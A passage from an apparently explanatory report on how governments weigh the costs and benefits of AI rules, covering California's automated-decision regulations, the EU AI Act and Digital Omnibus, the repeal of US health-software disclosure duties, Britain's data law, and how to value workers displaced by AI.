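The package still passes after the correction removes more than 85% of the benefits, but that result depends on the other assumptions. Without the fivefold increase for unreported crime, the ten-year benefits would be about $5 billion, and the package would fail. Genest and Williams note that ransomware, the source of the 20% rate, made up only 1% of the losses in 2023, and they suspect that most unreported crimes are small. They also doubt the 12.6% figure, because a study in the economists' own bibliography found no evidence that strong cybersecurity auditing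 led to fewer successful attacks.

They also object to the baseline. With the increase for unreported crime, the original forecast implies that Californian businesses would lose more than $520 billion a year to these crimes by 2036. Firms facing such losses would spend heavily on security even if the state didn't require audits, so a forecast in which they do nothing counts precautions they would have taken anyway as an effect of the rules.

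### The AI benefits that regulation might prevent

Genest and Williams also thought the economists had left out the largest cost. The $835 million covers programming, notices and opt-out links, but not a second, human process for every decision that people can opt out of, or staff to answer their questions. If the people who opt out differ from everyone else, the software may also become less reliable for those who remain. The benefits office in the earlier example would face the same costs if claimants could refuse its software.

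To suggest the scale, Genest and Williams cited a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. An equal gain in California would be worth $400 billion a year by 2036, so a rule that stifled even a small part of it could cost tens of billions. The calculation shows why the omission matters, but not that the cost is that large. The rules would have to block one-fortieth of the state's gains from AI to cause a loss of $10 billion a year. The Goldman Sachs figure covers all AI, while the draft rules dealt mainly with decisions about people, profiling and the training of certain systems. Genest and Williams did not estimate how much of the gain depends on those uses, and acknowledged that such effects are hard to quantify.

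Other businesses made the same complaint. One comment that the California Privacy Protection Agency published argued that the draft treated advertising as if it mattered as much as hiring or mortgages, and that the analysis left out the opportunities lost when firms avoided AI. After the agency had cut the rules back, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025) still objected that they would harm economic growth and innovation.

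Behnke and colleagues had addressed innovation, though Genest and Williams wrote as if they had not. They argued briefly that restrictions often push firms to develop new products, and they expected more investment in privacy technology. They added that no data were available to predict changes in innovation or productivity. A defender of the rules could also note that the draft did not ban automated decisions. A lender could keep using its software for everyone if it offered an appeal to a qualified person, although the appeals would cost money too.

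The critics have a stronger point about consistency. Behnke and colleagues assumed in their cost estimates that the ban on risky data uses would change nothing, because the law already forbade those uses. Yet they credited the risk assessments with preventing billions of dollars in losses. The assessments might do so by making firms notice risks they had overlooked, but then they might also lead firms to drop some projects that would have had value.

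The same standard should apply to benefits that the rules might create and benefits that they might prevent. If an analyst describes in words the discrimination that an opt-out might prevent, the analyst should also describe the quicker loan approvals or better medical research that the rules might discourage. California's economists wrote several pages about the benefits the rules might create and very little about those they might prevent, and they had no dollar figure for either.

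### The narrower rules of 2025

The California Privacy Protection Agency cut back its draft rules in May 2025, and its board adopted the final version on 24 July. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains the changes. The draft covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The final rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, meaning that nobody with the knowledge and authority to change the result reviews it. The rules on automated decisions no longer apply to advertising, monitoring workers and students, or training AI systems. The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list of significant decisions.

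It now estimated that 5,233 businesses, 10% of those covered by the privacy law, would have to follow the rules on automated decisions. Those rules would cost $448 million over ten years, about half of what the economists had expected for the first year alone. The ten-year cost of the whole package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, and the audits made up 71% of the new total.

Part of the saving came from a new baseline. The agency reasoned that existing law required businesses to protect personal data, so all of them should already be following a recognised security framework. It therefore cut the estimated audit hours for every business by 30%, a discount it had previously applied only to businesses known to use such a framework.

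The estimated benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion even though the rules had become weaker. The agency attributed the increase to the growing effect of audits after a slower start. But the ten-year period now ran from 2028 to 2037, and at the original growth rates, benefits in the last year alone would exceed $100 billion. The agency estimated $111 billion for 2037, so it evidently had not adopted the correction that Genest and Williams proposed. The job forecasts also improved, to a loss of 92,000 jobs in 2028 and a gain of 358,000 in 2037.

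The revised totals include what businesses saved when the agency narrowed the rules, but not what other people lost. The agency had dropped a requirement to test for discrimination in systems that identify or profile people by their faces or bodies, a notice telling people that software had made a decision against them, and the right to opt out of profiling for advertising. In 2024 the economists had described benefits from this kind of testing, openness and choice but had never put a number on them, so removing the protections did not reduce the total.

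The rules, which state officials approved in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. The adopted text gives businesses that already use automated decisionmaking technology for significant decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply. They have until the end of 2027 to assess the risks of data uses already under way. The first filings about those assessments are due in April 2028, and the audit requirement phases in between 2028 and 2030, depending on revenue, according to Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT, Cybersecurity and Risk Assessment Regulations*.

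## What have other governments counted when making AI rules?

California's economists estimated the cost of complying with the state's rules on automated decisions but described the benefits only in words. Officials in Brussels, Washington and London have also had difficulty putting a monetary value on the benefits of AI rules, when they imposed requirements and when they later loosened them.

### The EU's AI Act

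The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law bans a few uses of AI and barely regulates most others, but it sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. Developers of high-risk systems must, for example, check their training data, keep records and let a person oversee the system.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) estimated the cost of these duties. For an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, the supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on complying and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the compliance verified. The business or public body using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk.

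The Commission did not put a monetary value on the benefits, such as fewer discriminatory rejections and more public trust in AI. On the monetary figures alone, every option would have had a net cost and doing nothing would have been the best choice. The Commission instead rated five options, from a voluntary label to duties for every AI system, on criteria such as effectiveness and efficiency, with particular attention to fundamental rights. It chose duties for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest.

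Ratings let an effect with no monetary value influence the choice, which a net-benefit total cannot do. But they only rank the options. If one option protects rights better and costs €100 million more, the ratings don't show whether the extra protection is worth the money. The Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the first draft of the assessment in December 2020. The Board's *Opinion* on the revised version was positive.

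Critics mostly argued about the costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, wrote that the Act would add 17% to all AI spending and cost more than €30 billion by 2025. The 17% came from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which outside researchers wrote for the European Commission. CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute that worked on the study, replied that the think tank had misused an upper estimate. The figure included work that firms would have done anyway, and the think tank had applied it to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. If 5% to 15% of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, the cost would be €1.5 billion to €4.5 billion by the same arithmetic.

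The Commission's own figure may be too low. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, point out that the figure excluded some costs that the Commission's support study had counted. One disputed item was the quality management system (documented procedures for designing and checking a product), which can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that counting it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one.

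This argument is about the baseline, which differs from firm to firm. A maker of medical devices probably has such a system already. A start-up selling hiring software may not, in which case its costs would be many times the €7,000 average. The Commission did consider small firms separately, but an average per AI system hides this difference.

The assessment covered workers mainly as people hired, promoted or monitored using software. The Commission did not estimate the monetary value of jobs that AI might destroy or create, or of useful systems that firms might not build because of the new duties. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which the 2021 estimates did not cover.

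### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. One part, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed delaying and easing some duties in the AI Act. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) put the package's savings at up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Commission's *Digital Package* describes these as one-off savings from changes to the rules on data, AI and cybersecurity together, so the €5 billion is not an estimate of what easing the AI Act alone would save.

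The Commission published a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment. Its slides, which the Council of the EU circulated, list three public consultations, a call for evidence and a panel of small and medium-sized firms. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and argues that other effects could outweigh the savings. It describes the lack of a comprehensive assessment as especially serious where the changes might weaken protection of fundamental rights. Skiotytė's *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, also separates the parts that only cut paperwork from those that change the safeguards themselves.

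The Omnibus on AI is now law. Parliament approved it in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release dated 16 June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May, which conflicts with both. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Duties for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The law also tightened one protection by banning "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

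A practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards that firms can follow to show compliance were late. The European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Duties that firms don't know how to meet may protect few people, so the loss from postponing them could be small.

Still, somebody should have estimated the harm from the delay. Employers can use hiring software without the high-risk duties for 16 more months, and some applicants will miss out on a job or an explanation as a result. The 2021 assessment had no figure for the benefit of those duties, so in 2025 there was nothing to subtract from the savings.

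### Disclosure duties for health software in the United States

The clearest comparison is an American rule that one department imposed and then removed within three years. Most US hospitals keep patient records in government-certified software, which they need to take part in some Medicare programmes. This software often includes prediction tools, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

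The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finished a rule on these tools in December 2023 and published it in January 2024. From January 2025, developers of certified software had to tell users 31 things about each prediction tool, including who built and funded it, what data it was trained on, and how well it performed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. HHS (2023) said the information would let clinicians judge a tool's fairness as well as its safety. It also said certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals.

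HHS estimated both the costs and the benefits of this rule in dollars, which neither California nor the Commission had managed for its AI duties. It estimated that developers would need 2,200 to 4,600 hours to build what the rule required, and up to 1,370 hours a year to keep the information current and manage the risks. To estimate the benefits, HHS assumed that hospitals with better information would choose more accurate tools. It worked through two examples, sepsis and hospital stays that good outpatient care could have prevented. For sepsis alone, it estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years. It described the gains in fairness but did not quantify them.

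In December 2025, less than a year after the duties began, HHS proposed to remove them. HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) calculates the saving in developers' time. HHS assumed that yearly upkeep takes 12% of the hours needed to build the features and that the change would remove 80% of this upkeep, along with all the updating work:

lower estimate: 2,200 × 12% × 80% = 211 hours per product

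upper estimate: 4,600 × 12% × 80% + 1,370 = 1,812 hours per product

With 232 certified products and a labour cost of $139 an hour, this comes to between $6.8 million and $58.4 million a year. Developers had already spent the money to build the features, so removing the duties could not recover it.

On the cost side, HHS expected only the time it takes to read the new rule. It multiplied 644 readers by four hours at $110.30 an hour to get $284,132. HHS did not count the $3 billion from better sepsis detection as a loss because it had concluded that the benefit was not happening.

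HHS gave several reasons. Developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the disclosures. It knew of no public evidence that anyone in a hospital had ever opened the disclosures, or that the duties had led a hospital to drop a bad tool or test a tool on its own patients. It noted that other technology companies selling similar AI tools did not face the same duties. President Trump had also revoked the two executive orders on equity and AI safety that HHS had cited when it adopted the rule.

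Some of this is persuasive. The $3 billion was an upper estimate that rested on an assumption about how hospitals buy software, and the true figure may be close to zero if nobody reads the disclosures. An agency should be willing to correct its own forecast. But the evidence was thin. The letter HHS cites from an association of developers, who pay for the disclosures, dates from April 2025, less than four months after the duties began. The argument about unread disclosures also doesn't apply to the duty to manage risks, which could protect patients even if no doctor read the disclosures.

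HHS also treated missing evidence on costs differently from missing evidence on benefits. It said it knew of no published evidence on what developers spend each year to keep a certification, so it estimated this from developers' feedback and its own judgement of how complex each requirement was. For benefits, it used a figure of zero because it lacked published evidence.

A break-even calculation would have helped here by focusing officials on the right number. Spread evenly, $3 billion over ten years is $300 million a year, so keeping the disclosures would be worthwhile if they delivered between about 2% and 20% of the sepsis benefit that HHS had forecast, even if they did nothing for any other illness. Officials could have reasonably disagreed about whether the true figure was above or below that.

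HHS expected gains beyond the savings but did not put a dollar value on them. It assumed that developers would spend the money they saved on new technology instead of cutting prices, and that hospitals would still benefit. Better tools could save lives, and a complete analysis would estimate this as carefully as the loss of information. At the upper estimate, the savings amount to about 200 full-time jobs' worth of work a year. HHS counted these hours only as a gain and did not consider what the people who did the work would do next.

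HHS published the final rule on 28 October 2026, removing both the disclosures and the risk-management duty. Under HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most changes take effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication, and the rest on 1 January 2027. In August, the Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) had argued that the change would weaken oversight when it needed strengthening.

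The final rule was much narrower than the proposal in other respects. HHS had proposed removing 34 of the 60 requirements for certified software but removed 14, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, also describes the agency as having significantly scaled back its approach. Yet the forecast savings for the whole package hardly changed. HHS estimated $1.53 billion for the proposal, and Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives $1.55 billion for the final rule. HHS must have raised its estimates for the remaining changes or altered how it added them up.

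### Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act

Britain loosened its limits on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Before the Act, an organisation could let software alone make a decision with serious effects on someone only if the person explicitly consented, a contract required it or a law allowed it. The Act permits such decisions on most other legal grounds, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about the decision, let them challenge it and let them ask for a human to step in.

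When ministers introduced the bill in October 2024, they forecast that it would add about £10 billion to the economy over ten years. Much of the bill had nothing to do with automated decisions, including its provisions on digital identity checks and a map of underground pipes and cables. The total therefore doesn't show what the government thought the looser limits on automated decisions were worth, or what people might lose by them.

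Ministers also forecast that the bill would free up 1.5 million hours of police time a year, because officers would no longer have to write down why they had looked up someone's personal record. Those hours are easy to value in money, but there is no hourly rate for the protection that written reasons gave, to some extent, against officers looking up a neighbour or a former partner. The government argued that this protection was worth little because an officer with a bad motive was unlikely to record it honestly.

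British officials examined rights mainly as a legal question. They published a separate memorandum on whether the bill was compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, as is usual for government bills. Unlike a cost-benefit analysis, this check can stop a bill that breaches the Convention, but it does not measure how much privacy people lose under a bill that passes.

### The answers side by side

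| | What had a price | Group treated separately | Workers | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act (2021) | Cost of compliance | Small firms | People whom software assesses | Rated |
| EU, Digital Omnibus (2025) | Savings on administration | Small and medium-sized firms | Staff time saved | Described |
| US, disclosure duties imposed (2024) | Developers' time; better detection of sepsis; avoidable hospital stays | Small firms | Hours, as a cost | Described |
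| US, disclosure duties removed (2025 proposal) | Developers' time saved; time to read the rule | Small firms | Hours, as a saving | Not counted |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act (2024 assessment) | Gains from the whole Act | Small firms | Police and health staff time saved | Separate legal check |

None of these governments assigned a monetary value to rights. The Commission rated them in 2021. HHS described fairness in words in 2024, then left it out of its estimate of what removing the duties would cost. The analyses cover small firms separately because the rules for writing such analyses require it, but they don't give a comparable monetary breakdown for the job applicants, patients or benefit claimants whom the software assesses.

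Governments can put a monetary value on compliance whether they are adding a duty or removing one. When they add a duty, compliance counts as a cost, and officials have to argue that benefits without a monetary value justify it. When they remove the duty, the avoided compliance work counts as a saving while the lost benefits are left out of the monetised total, so that total favours removal almost automatically. In the United States, Executive Order 14192 adds to this effect by telling agencies to offset the cost of each new regulation by eliminating the costs of at least ten old ones. Lost benefits do not count against those savings.

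Five analyses are too few to prove a general pattern, and there are innocent explanations for part of it. Regulators know more about a duty after it has been in force, and some duties turn out to be useless. The American case also shows that a benefit can be dropped even after it has been given a dollar value. Better sepsis detection had one in 2024, and HHS dropped it two years later without measuring whether hospitals had chosen better tools.

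## Does a job lost to AI count as a cost?

When HHS valued the work that its repeal would save developers, it counted every hour as a gain, which is the standard treatment. Cost-benefit analysis treats labour as an input, like steel or electricity, and an hour of it costs society whatever that hour could have produced elsewhere. An employer who needs fewer hours frees the rest for other uses.

A hypothetical insurer employs 100 claims clerks at $50,000 a year each. It buys AI software that does the same work for $2.5 million a year, half the clerks' combined pay, and lays them all off.

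| Each year | Insurer | Clerks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages the insurer stops paying | +$5.0 million | −$5.0 million | 0 |
| Software | −$2.5 million | 0 | −$2.5 million |
| Pay in the clerks' next jobs | 0 | +$5.0 million | +$5.0 million |
| Net effect | +$2.5 million | 0 | +$2.5 million |

The wages the clerks lose are a transfer to the insurer, so they cancel out. The clerks then find other jobs at the same pay and produce $5 million worth of something else. Society gains $2.5 million a year, which the insurer keeps or passes on in lower premiums.

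This reasoning has considerable historical support. If analysts had counted the full wage of every job that ended as a loss, few labour-saving machines would have passed a cost-benefit test. Layoffs are also routine. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) estimated that there were about 9 million a quarter in the United States, and thought that many job losses, perhaps most, involve little financial hardship. But the table's result depends on its third line, where the clerks move immediately to jobs that pay as well.

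### When the next job is late or worse

A clerk who spends six months looking for work produces nothing for an employer in that time. Her time has some value, for instance if she looks after her children, so the loss is smaller than the wages she misses. It is still a real loss, because no one else's gain offsets it.

Some skills also lose their value. A clerk with ten years at the insurer knows its systems, policies and difficult customers. After the layoff, the insurer no longer uses that knowledge, and other employers won't pay for it.

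Other clerks may have earned more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because a union bargained for it or the insurer wanted to keep experienced staff. Suppose their next jobs pay $40,000. The extra $10,000 was a transfer from the insurer, so the clerks' loss is the insurer's gain and the two cancel out, as in the textbook account. But the clerks produce $4 million a year in their new jobs, so the total gain falls from $2.5 million to $1.5 million. An analyst who values the freed hours at the old wage overstates the gain by $1 million a year.

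Layoffs also put pressure on public budgets, because unemployed people draw benefits and pay less tax. Most of that is a transfer between the clerks and other taxpayers. The real cost is the harm done by the taxes raised to fill the gap, which the 1992 Circular A-94 puts at 25 cents per dollar. For AI as a whole, the budget may gain more from growth than it loses on layoffs. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that if AI added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and cost no jobs, US federal debt after 30 years would be lower by 39% of GDP. About three-quarters of the reduction comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy, and they doubt that Congress would let it fall that far behind.

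### What displaced workers lose

Davis and von Wachter measured how far earnings fall after a layoff and how long they stay down. They used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 and concentrated on men aged 50 or under who lost a job they had held for at least three years when an employer with at least 50 staff cut its workforce by 30% or more. Economists call people who lose steady jobs like this displaced workers. The researchers compared these men's earnings with those of similar men who stayed with their employers, allowing for each man's usual earnings and for the different growth of high and low wages.

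In the first year, displaced men earned 25% less than before if they lost their jobs while the economy was growing, and 39% less if they lost them in a recession. Ten to 20 years later, the gap was still about 10% for men laid off during growth and 15% to 20% for those laid off in a recession. Over 20 years, discounted at 5%, men lost an average of 1.71 years of earnings. The loss was 1.4 years for men laid off when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. Women lost about 1.5 years on average.

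The estimated loss could be too high if employers lay off their weaker workers first, since those workers' pay would have lagged anyway. The researchers checked this by comparing everyone at firms that made mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at firms that did not, and the results were very similar. The estimate changes more, falling by about a quarter, when the comparison group includes people who quit or left in smaller layoffs.

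Davis and von Wachter also checked whether the leading economic models of unemployment could produce losses this large. Even a version in which workers restart on low wages and climb back up produced losses less than a quarter as large. Economists who rely on such models will therefore tend to treat a layoff as a minor event for the worker.

For the insurer's 100 clerks, the average figure gives

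100 × $50,000 × 1.71 = $8.55 million.

This is a one-off sum, while the software saves $2.5 million every year. If the saving lasts 20 years, it is worth $32.7 million at the same 5% discount rate, so the software still passes easily after the analyst subtracts the clerks' loss. The next table shows how small the saving would have to be to change the result.

| Case | Years of earnings lost | Loss for 100 clerks | Yearly saving that would cover the loss |
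|---|---|---|---|
| Milder case | 0.9 | $4.7 million | 7% of the old payroll |
| Unemployment below 6% | 1.4 | $7.0 million | 11% |
| Average | 1.71 | $8.6 million | 13% |
| Unemployment above 8% | 2.8 | $14.0 million | 21% |

The milder case assumes six months without work and then 9% lower pay until the end of the sixth year, because the mass-layoff figures probably overstate the loss in a typical layoff. Those figures describe people with steady jobs at larger firms, and finding work is harder when hundreds of them are looking in one town at once.

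Software that halves the cost of the work saves more than the clerks lose in every row of the table. Software that saves 10% of the payroll saves less than their average loss, since $500,000 a year for 20 years has a present value of only $6.5 million. The insurer would still buy it, because the clerks bear the loss. Counting displacement therefore changes the result mainly for AI that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces.

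The earnings figure leaves out health. Davis and von Wachter review a study of men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. Their death rates at first rose by as much as 100%, and if the increase that remained were permanent, it would shorten their lives by one to one and a half years. An analyst could price this by spreading the usual $13 million for a statistical life over 40 remaining years, which gives $325,000 a year. One year lost by each of the 100 clerks would come to $32.5 million, or about $7.5 million if the lost year lies 30 years ahead and the analyst discounts it at 5%. That is close to the loss of earnings. The Pennsylvania layoffs were a very bad case because they came during a deep recession, but researchers have also found higher death rates after layoffs in Sweden and Norway, where everyone has public health insurance. A parent's job loss also tends to lower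 children's achievement at school.

It is unclear how well these figures apply to AI. After an ordinary mass layoff, competitors may still want the workers' skills. If software can handle claims at every insurer, claims-handling skills lose their value everywhere, and the workers' losses could be larger. An insurer might instead stop hiring and let its staff shrink as people retire. Nobody is displaced in that case, but the cost falls on young applicants who are never hired, and studies of displaced workers don't include them.

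### A price for unemployment

Posner and Masur (2011), in *Regulation, Unemployment, and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, proposed that agencies count job losses as a cost. They complained that agencies often forecast a rule's effect on jobs, sometimes wrongly, without explaining how they weigh it against the rule's net benefits. They argued that an agency should predict how many people the rule will put out of work and multiply that number by a dollar value per person, which they thought could exceed $100,000. Including harm to other people, they put the value as high as $260,000 for a worker earning $50,000. At $100,000 per person, a rule with a net benefit of $20 million before counting job losses would only break even if it put 200 people out of work.

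Job losses to AI can be a cost even if new jobs elsewhere offset them. A rule that closes one plant creates work for the makers of the equipment it requires, and AI that replaces clerks creates work for electricians at data centres. Over several years, total employment depends more on overall spending than on any single rule, and some studies of American air-pollution rules in the 1980s found net effects on employment close to zero. But the laid-off clerk seldom becomes the electrician, and displaced workers lost about a year's earnings even when national unemployment was below 5%. Because jobs are gained as well as lost, an agency that counts a cost for each person a rule puts out of work should also count a benefit when the rule brings an unemployed person into a job.

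Another objection is double counting. Lost earnings before tax already include the tax the worker would have paid, so an analyst who adds the treasury's lost revenue counts the same dollars twice. Unemployment benefits reduce the worker's loss by the amount they cost taxpayers, so adding them to the total also double counts. An analyst can avoid both errors by keeping a separate column for each party, as in the insurer's table.

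Choosing a value is harder. Posner and Masur's $100,000 is two years' pay for one of the clerks, more than the average loss in the mass layoffs Davis and von Wachter studied. Most rules cause scattered job losses, many among people who have not held their jobs for long, and the figure looks high for them. The right value also depends on the unemployment rate when the layoff happens, which an agency writing a rule years in advance cannot know.

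### How should a company with a conscience price AI?

Whether wider use of AI is good for people on balance depends on how an analyst sets workers' losses against everyone else's gains. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work this out for a company that cares about more than its profit. (Restrepo is also on an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.) In their model one company sells an AI that can do a certain job as well as a person. If it cared only about profit, it would follow a rule that economists have long used for a monopoly:

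(*P* − *MC*) / *P* = 1 / *ε*

Here *P* is the price, *MC* is the cost of supplying one more unit, and *ε* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If sales fall by 4%, a quarter of the price is margin. Lehr and Restrepo show that a socially minded company replaces the 1 with a number *M*, which has four parts:

*M* = 1 − *μ* + distribution + stability

The 1 stands for profit. The weight *μ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the company cares about everyone's welfare and pulls the price down towards cost. The distribution term raises the price if the AI competes with poorer workers and lowers it if it competes with richer ones. The stability term adds up the percentage falls in workers' pay. It always raises the price and can push *M* above 1, which means the company charges more than an ordinary monopolist.

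The weight on welfare favours low prices because customers' savings cancel out workers' losses, as in the insurer's table. In the model, human work and AI work are interchangeable, so workers' pay falls with the price of the AI. When the price falls by a dollar, workers lose a dollar on each unit they supply and their customers save that dollar. The net gain comes from the extra work that customers buy at the lower price, because each extra unit is worth more to them than it costs to supply.

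Lehr and Restrepo then put numbers to the formula for 525 American occupations. They assume that AI does each job at half the human cost, total demand for the work rises by about 3% when its price falls by 1%, and 4% of workers leave the occupation each year. The welfare-minded company would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the public. At launch, the profit-maximising company charges about 32% above cost and the welfare-minded company about 15%. The first-year results below apply these markups to the 100 clerks, with AI that costs $25,000 to do one clerk's work for a year.

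| | Profit-maximising company | Welfare-minded company |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one clerk's yearly work | $33,000 | $28,750 |
| Work that customers buy, in full-time jobs | 348 | 526 |
| Total pay of the 100 clerks | $3.30 million | $2.88 million |
| AI company's profit | $1.98 million | $1.60 million |

Compared with the monopoly price, the lower price costs the clerks about $425,000 a year and the company about $385,000, but customers gain about $1.8 million. The net gain is roughly $1 million, although each clerk who stays earns $4,250 less.

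A company that puts stability first counts its profit and the clerks' $425,000 but leaves out the customers' $1.8 million. Both are reasons not to make the cut, so it charges more than the monopolist at first, especially for AI that replaces low-paid work, where a given loss is a larger share of someone's pay. Lehr and Restrepo suggest that a company might behave this way because people notice a pay cut more than slightly cheaper goods, they may see a sudden fall in their wages as unfair, and an angry public could be bad for the company. These are reasons to care about sudden losses, but a cost-benefit analysis that adopted the company's rule would omit a large benefit to customers.

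A mixed company, which weighs profit, welfare and stability, charges about 33% above cost for AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and 15% above cost for AI that replaces the highest-paid. As workers move to other occupations, the markup settles at 20% regardless of which workers the AI replaces. Giving extra weight to poorer workers changes little in this model, partly because many low-paid workers live in middle-income households. The average cashier's household, for example, is at the 42nd percentile of income.

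These results depend on the company's market power. A monopolist already limits how much AI it sells, which protects workers but hurts customers, so there is a lot to gain from a lower price. If several AI companies compete, prices are already near cost and another cut adds little. Protecting workers is then the main reason to depart from the market price. Lehr and Restrepo also calculate that a government planner who gave welfare and stability equal weight would add 7% to the cost of AI that replaces the lowest-paid jobs and less than 1% for the highest-paid, and would phase out the charge over time. With the clerks' figures, the price would be at most $26,750, lower than either company's.

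The model leaves out several of the costs described above. Its clerks accept lower pay or move to other work, but nobody spends months unemployed, loses ten years of knowledge about one employer or falls ill. Adding these costs would strengthen the case for a slower start, but it would not restore the stability-first rule, because the customers' gains would still count. Lehr and Restrepo also leave out catastrophic and wider social risks from AI.

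Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach a similar view of monopoly using a different model, in which people build the AI. A monopolist slows the replacement of workers and limits the fall in their wages, but it also shrinks the total that a government could redistribute. They show that taxes on the engineers and other workers whose pay AI raises could leave everyone better off than before AI. The tax rate needed to keep replaceable workers at their old standard of living would rise at first and then fall as the economy grew. The model assumes that taxes don't affect how much people work, so real taxes would work less well. As with the compensation test, the winners might not actually pay, and here a legislature would decide whether they do.

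### How many jobs?

To put a price on displacement, an analyst needs the number of workers displaced and a value for each, and research from 2026 gives widely different numbers. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to business productivity growth over the next decade. Dynan and colleagues describe four possible futures over 30 years, without assigning probabilities. Two involve no job losses. In the third, unemployment ends up one percentage point higher, and another 1% of adults stop working or looking for work. In the fourth, unemployment is two points higher, 4% of adults leave the labour force, and all the extra income goes to the wealthiest owners of capital. Dynan and colleagues also cite contrary research, including work by Cruces and others suggesting that AI may help less-educated workers most, and Jones's finding that output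 per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years despite many new technologies. In Jackson and Kanik's model, replaceable workers all find other tasks, but their wages fall even as the economy grows. Neither paper gives a count of jobs already lost, because Dynan and colleagues leave aside AI's immediate effects and Jackson and Kanik work from theory.

### Jobs lost to the rule and jobs lost to the AI

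Uncertainty about how many people AI will displace should affect every analysis of AI equally, but the baseline lets it affect some entries and not others. If the forecast of the world without the rule leaves out this displacement, the rule gets no credit for slowing it. The analysis still counts the jobs that compliance costs may destroy, as California's forecast did, because they are an effect of the rule. Executive Order 12866 adds to this imbalance by listing employment only among the costs.

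Farber (2015) wrote *Accounting for Job Loss* when Republicans in Congress chose Keith Hall to run the Congressional Budget Office. Hall had argued that regulation causes unemployment and that cost-benefit analysis should include the harm. Farber agreed in principle, but added that the special harm of losing a job should be counted for all other government decisions as well as for regulations. For AI, that would cover subsidies for adoption, the repeal of safeguards and an agency's own purchases. Suppose the benefits office that saves $60 million a year from its software does so partly by dismissing 600 caseworkers who earn $50,000 each. At Davis and von Wachter's average, the caseworkers would lose about $51 million in total, nearly all of the first year's $54 million net benefit. Savings in later years would still give the software a net benefit, but the analysis would include the caseworkers'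 loss.

Counting displacement does not always make a rule worthwhile. A regulation that delayed the insurer's software by two years would cost the insurer $4.9 million in lost savings. If the same 100 clerks lost their jobs when the delay ended, the regulation would only have postponed their loss, a benefit worth about $0.8 million.

The delay is worth more if workers can use the time to adjust. Dynan and colleagues point out that when demand for a skill falls gradually, some workers retire and new ones choose other fields, so fewer people lose their jobs. If 30 of the clerks retire or move to other jobs by choice during the two years, the delay is worth $3.1 million, which is still less than the $4.9 million of lost savings. But if the software saved only 20% of the payroll instead of half, the lost savings would be about $2 million, and the delay would be worth more than it cost.

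## What would distributional weights change?

Every total so far has counted a dollar the same whoever gained or lost it, including the $54 million a year that the benefits office gained in the standard analysis. Distributional weights drop that assumption. The analyst multiplies each person's gains and losses by a weight before adding them up:

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^*ε*

The reference income is usually the national median, so someone with that income has a weight of 1. The exponent *ε* is the elasticity of marginal utility, which sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If *ε* is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If it is 1.4, doubling their income cuts that value by 62%. If it is zero, every weight is 1 and the weighted total equals the standard one.

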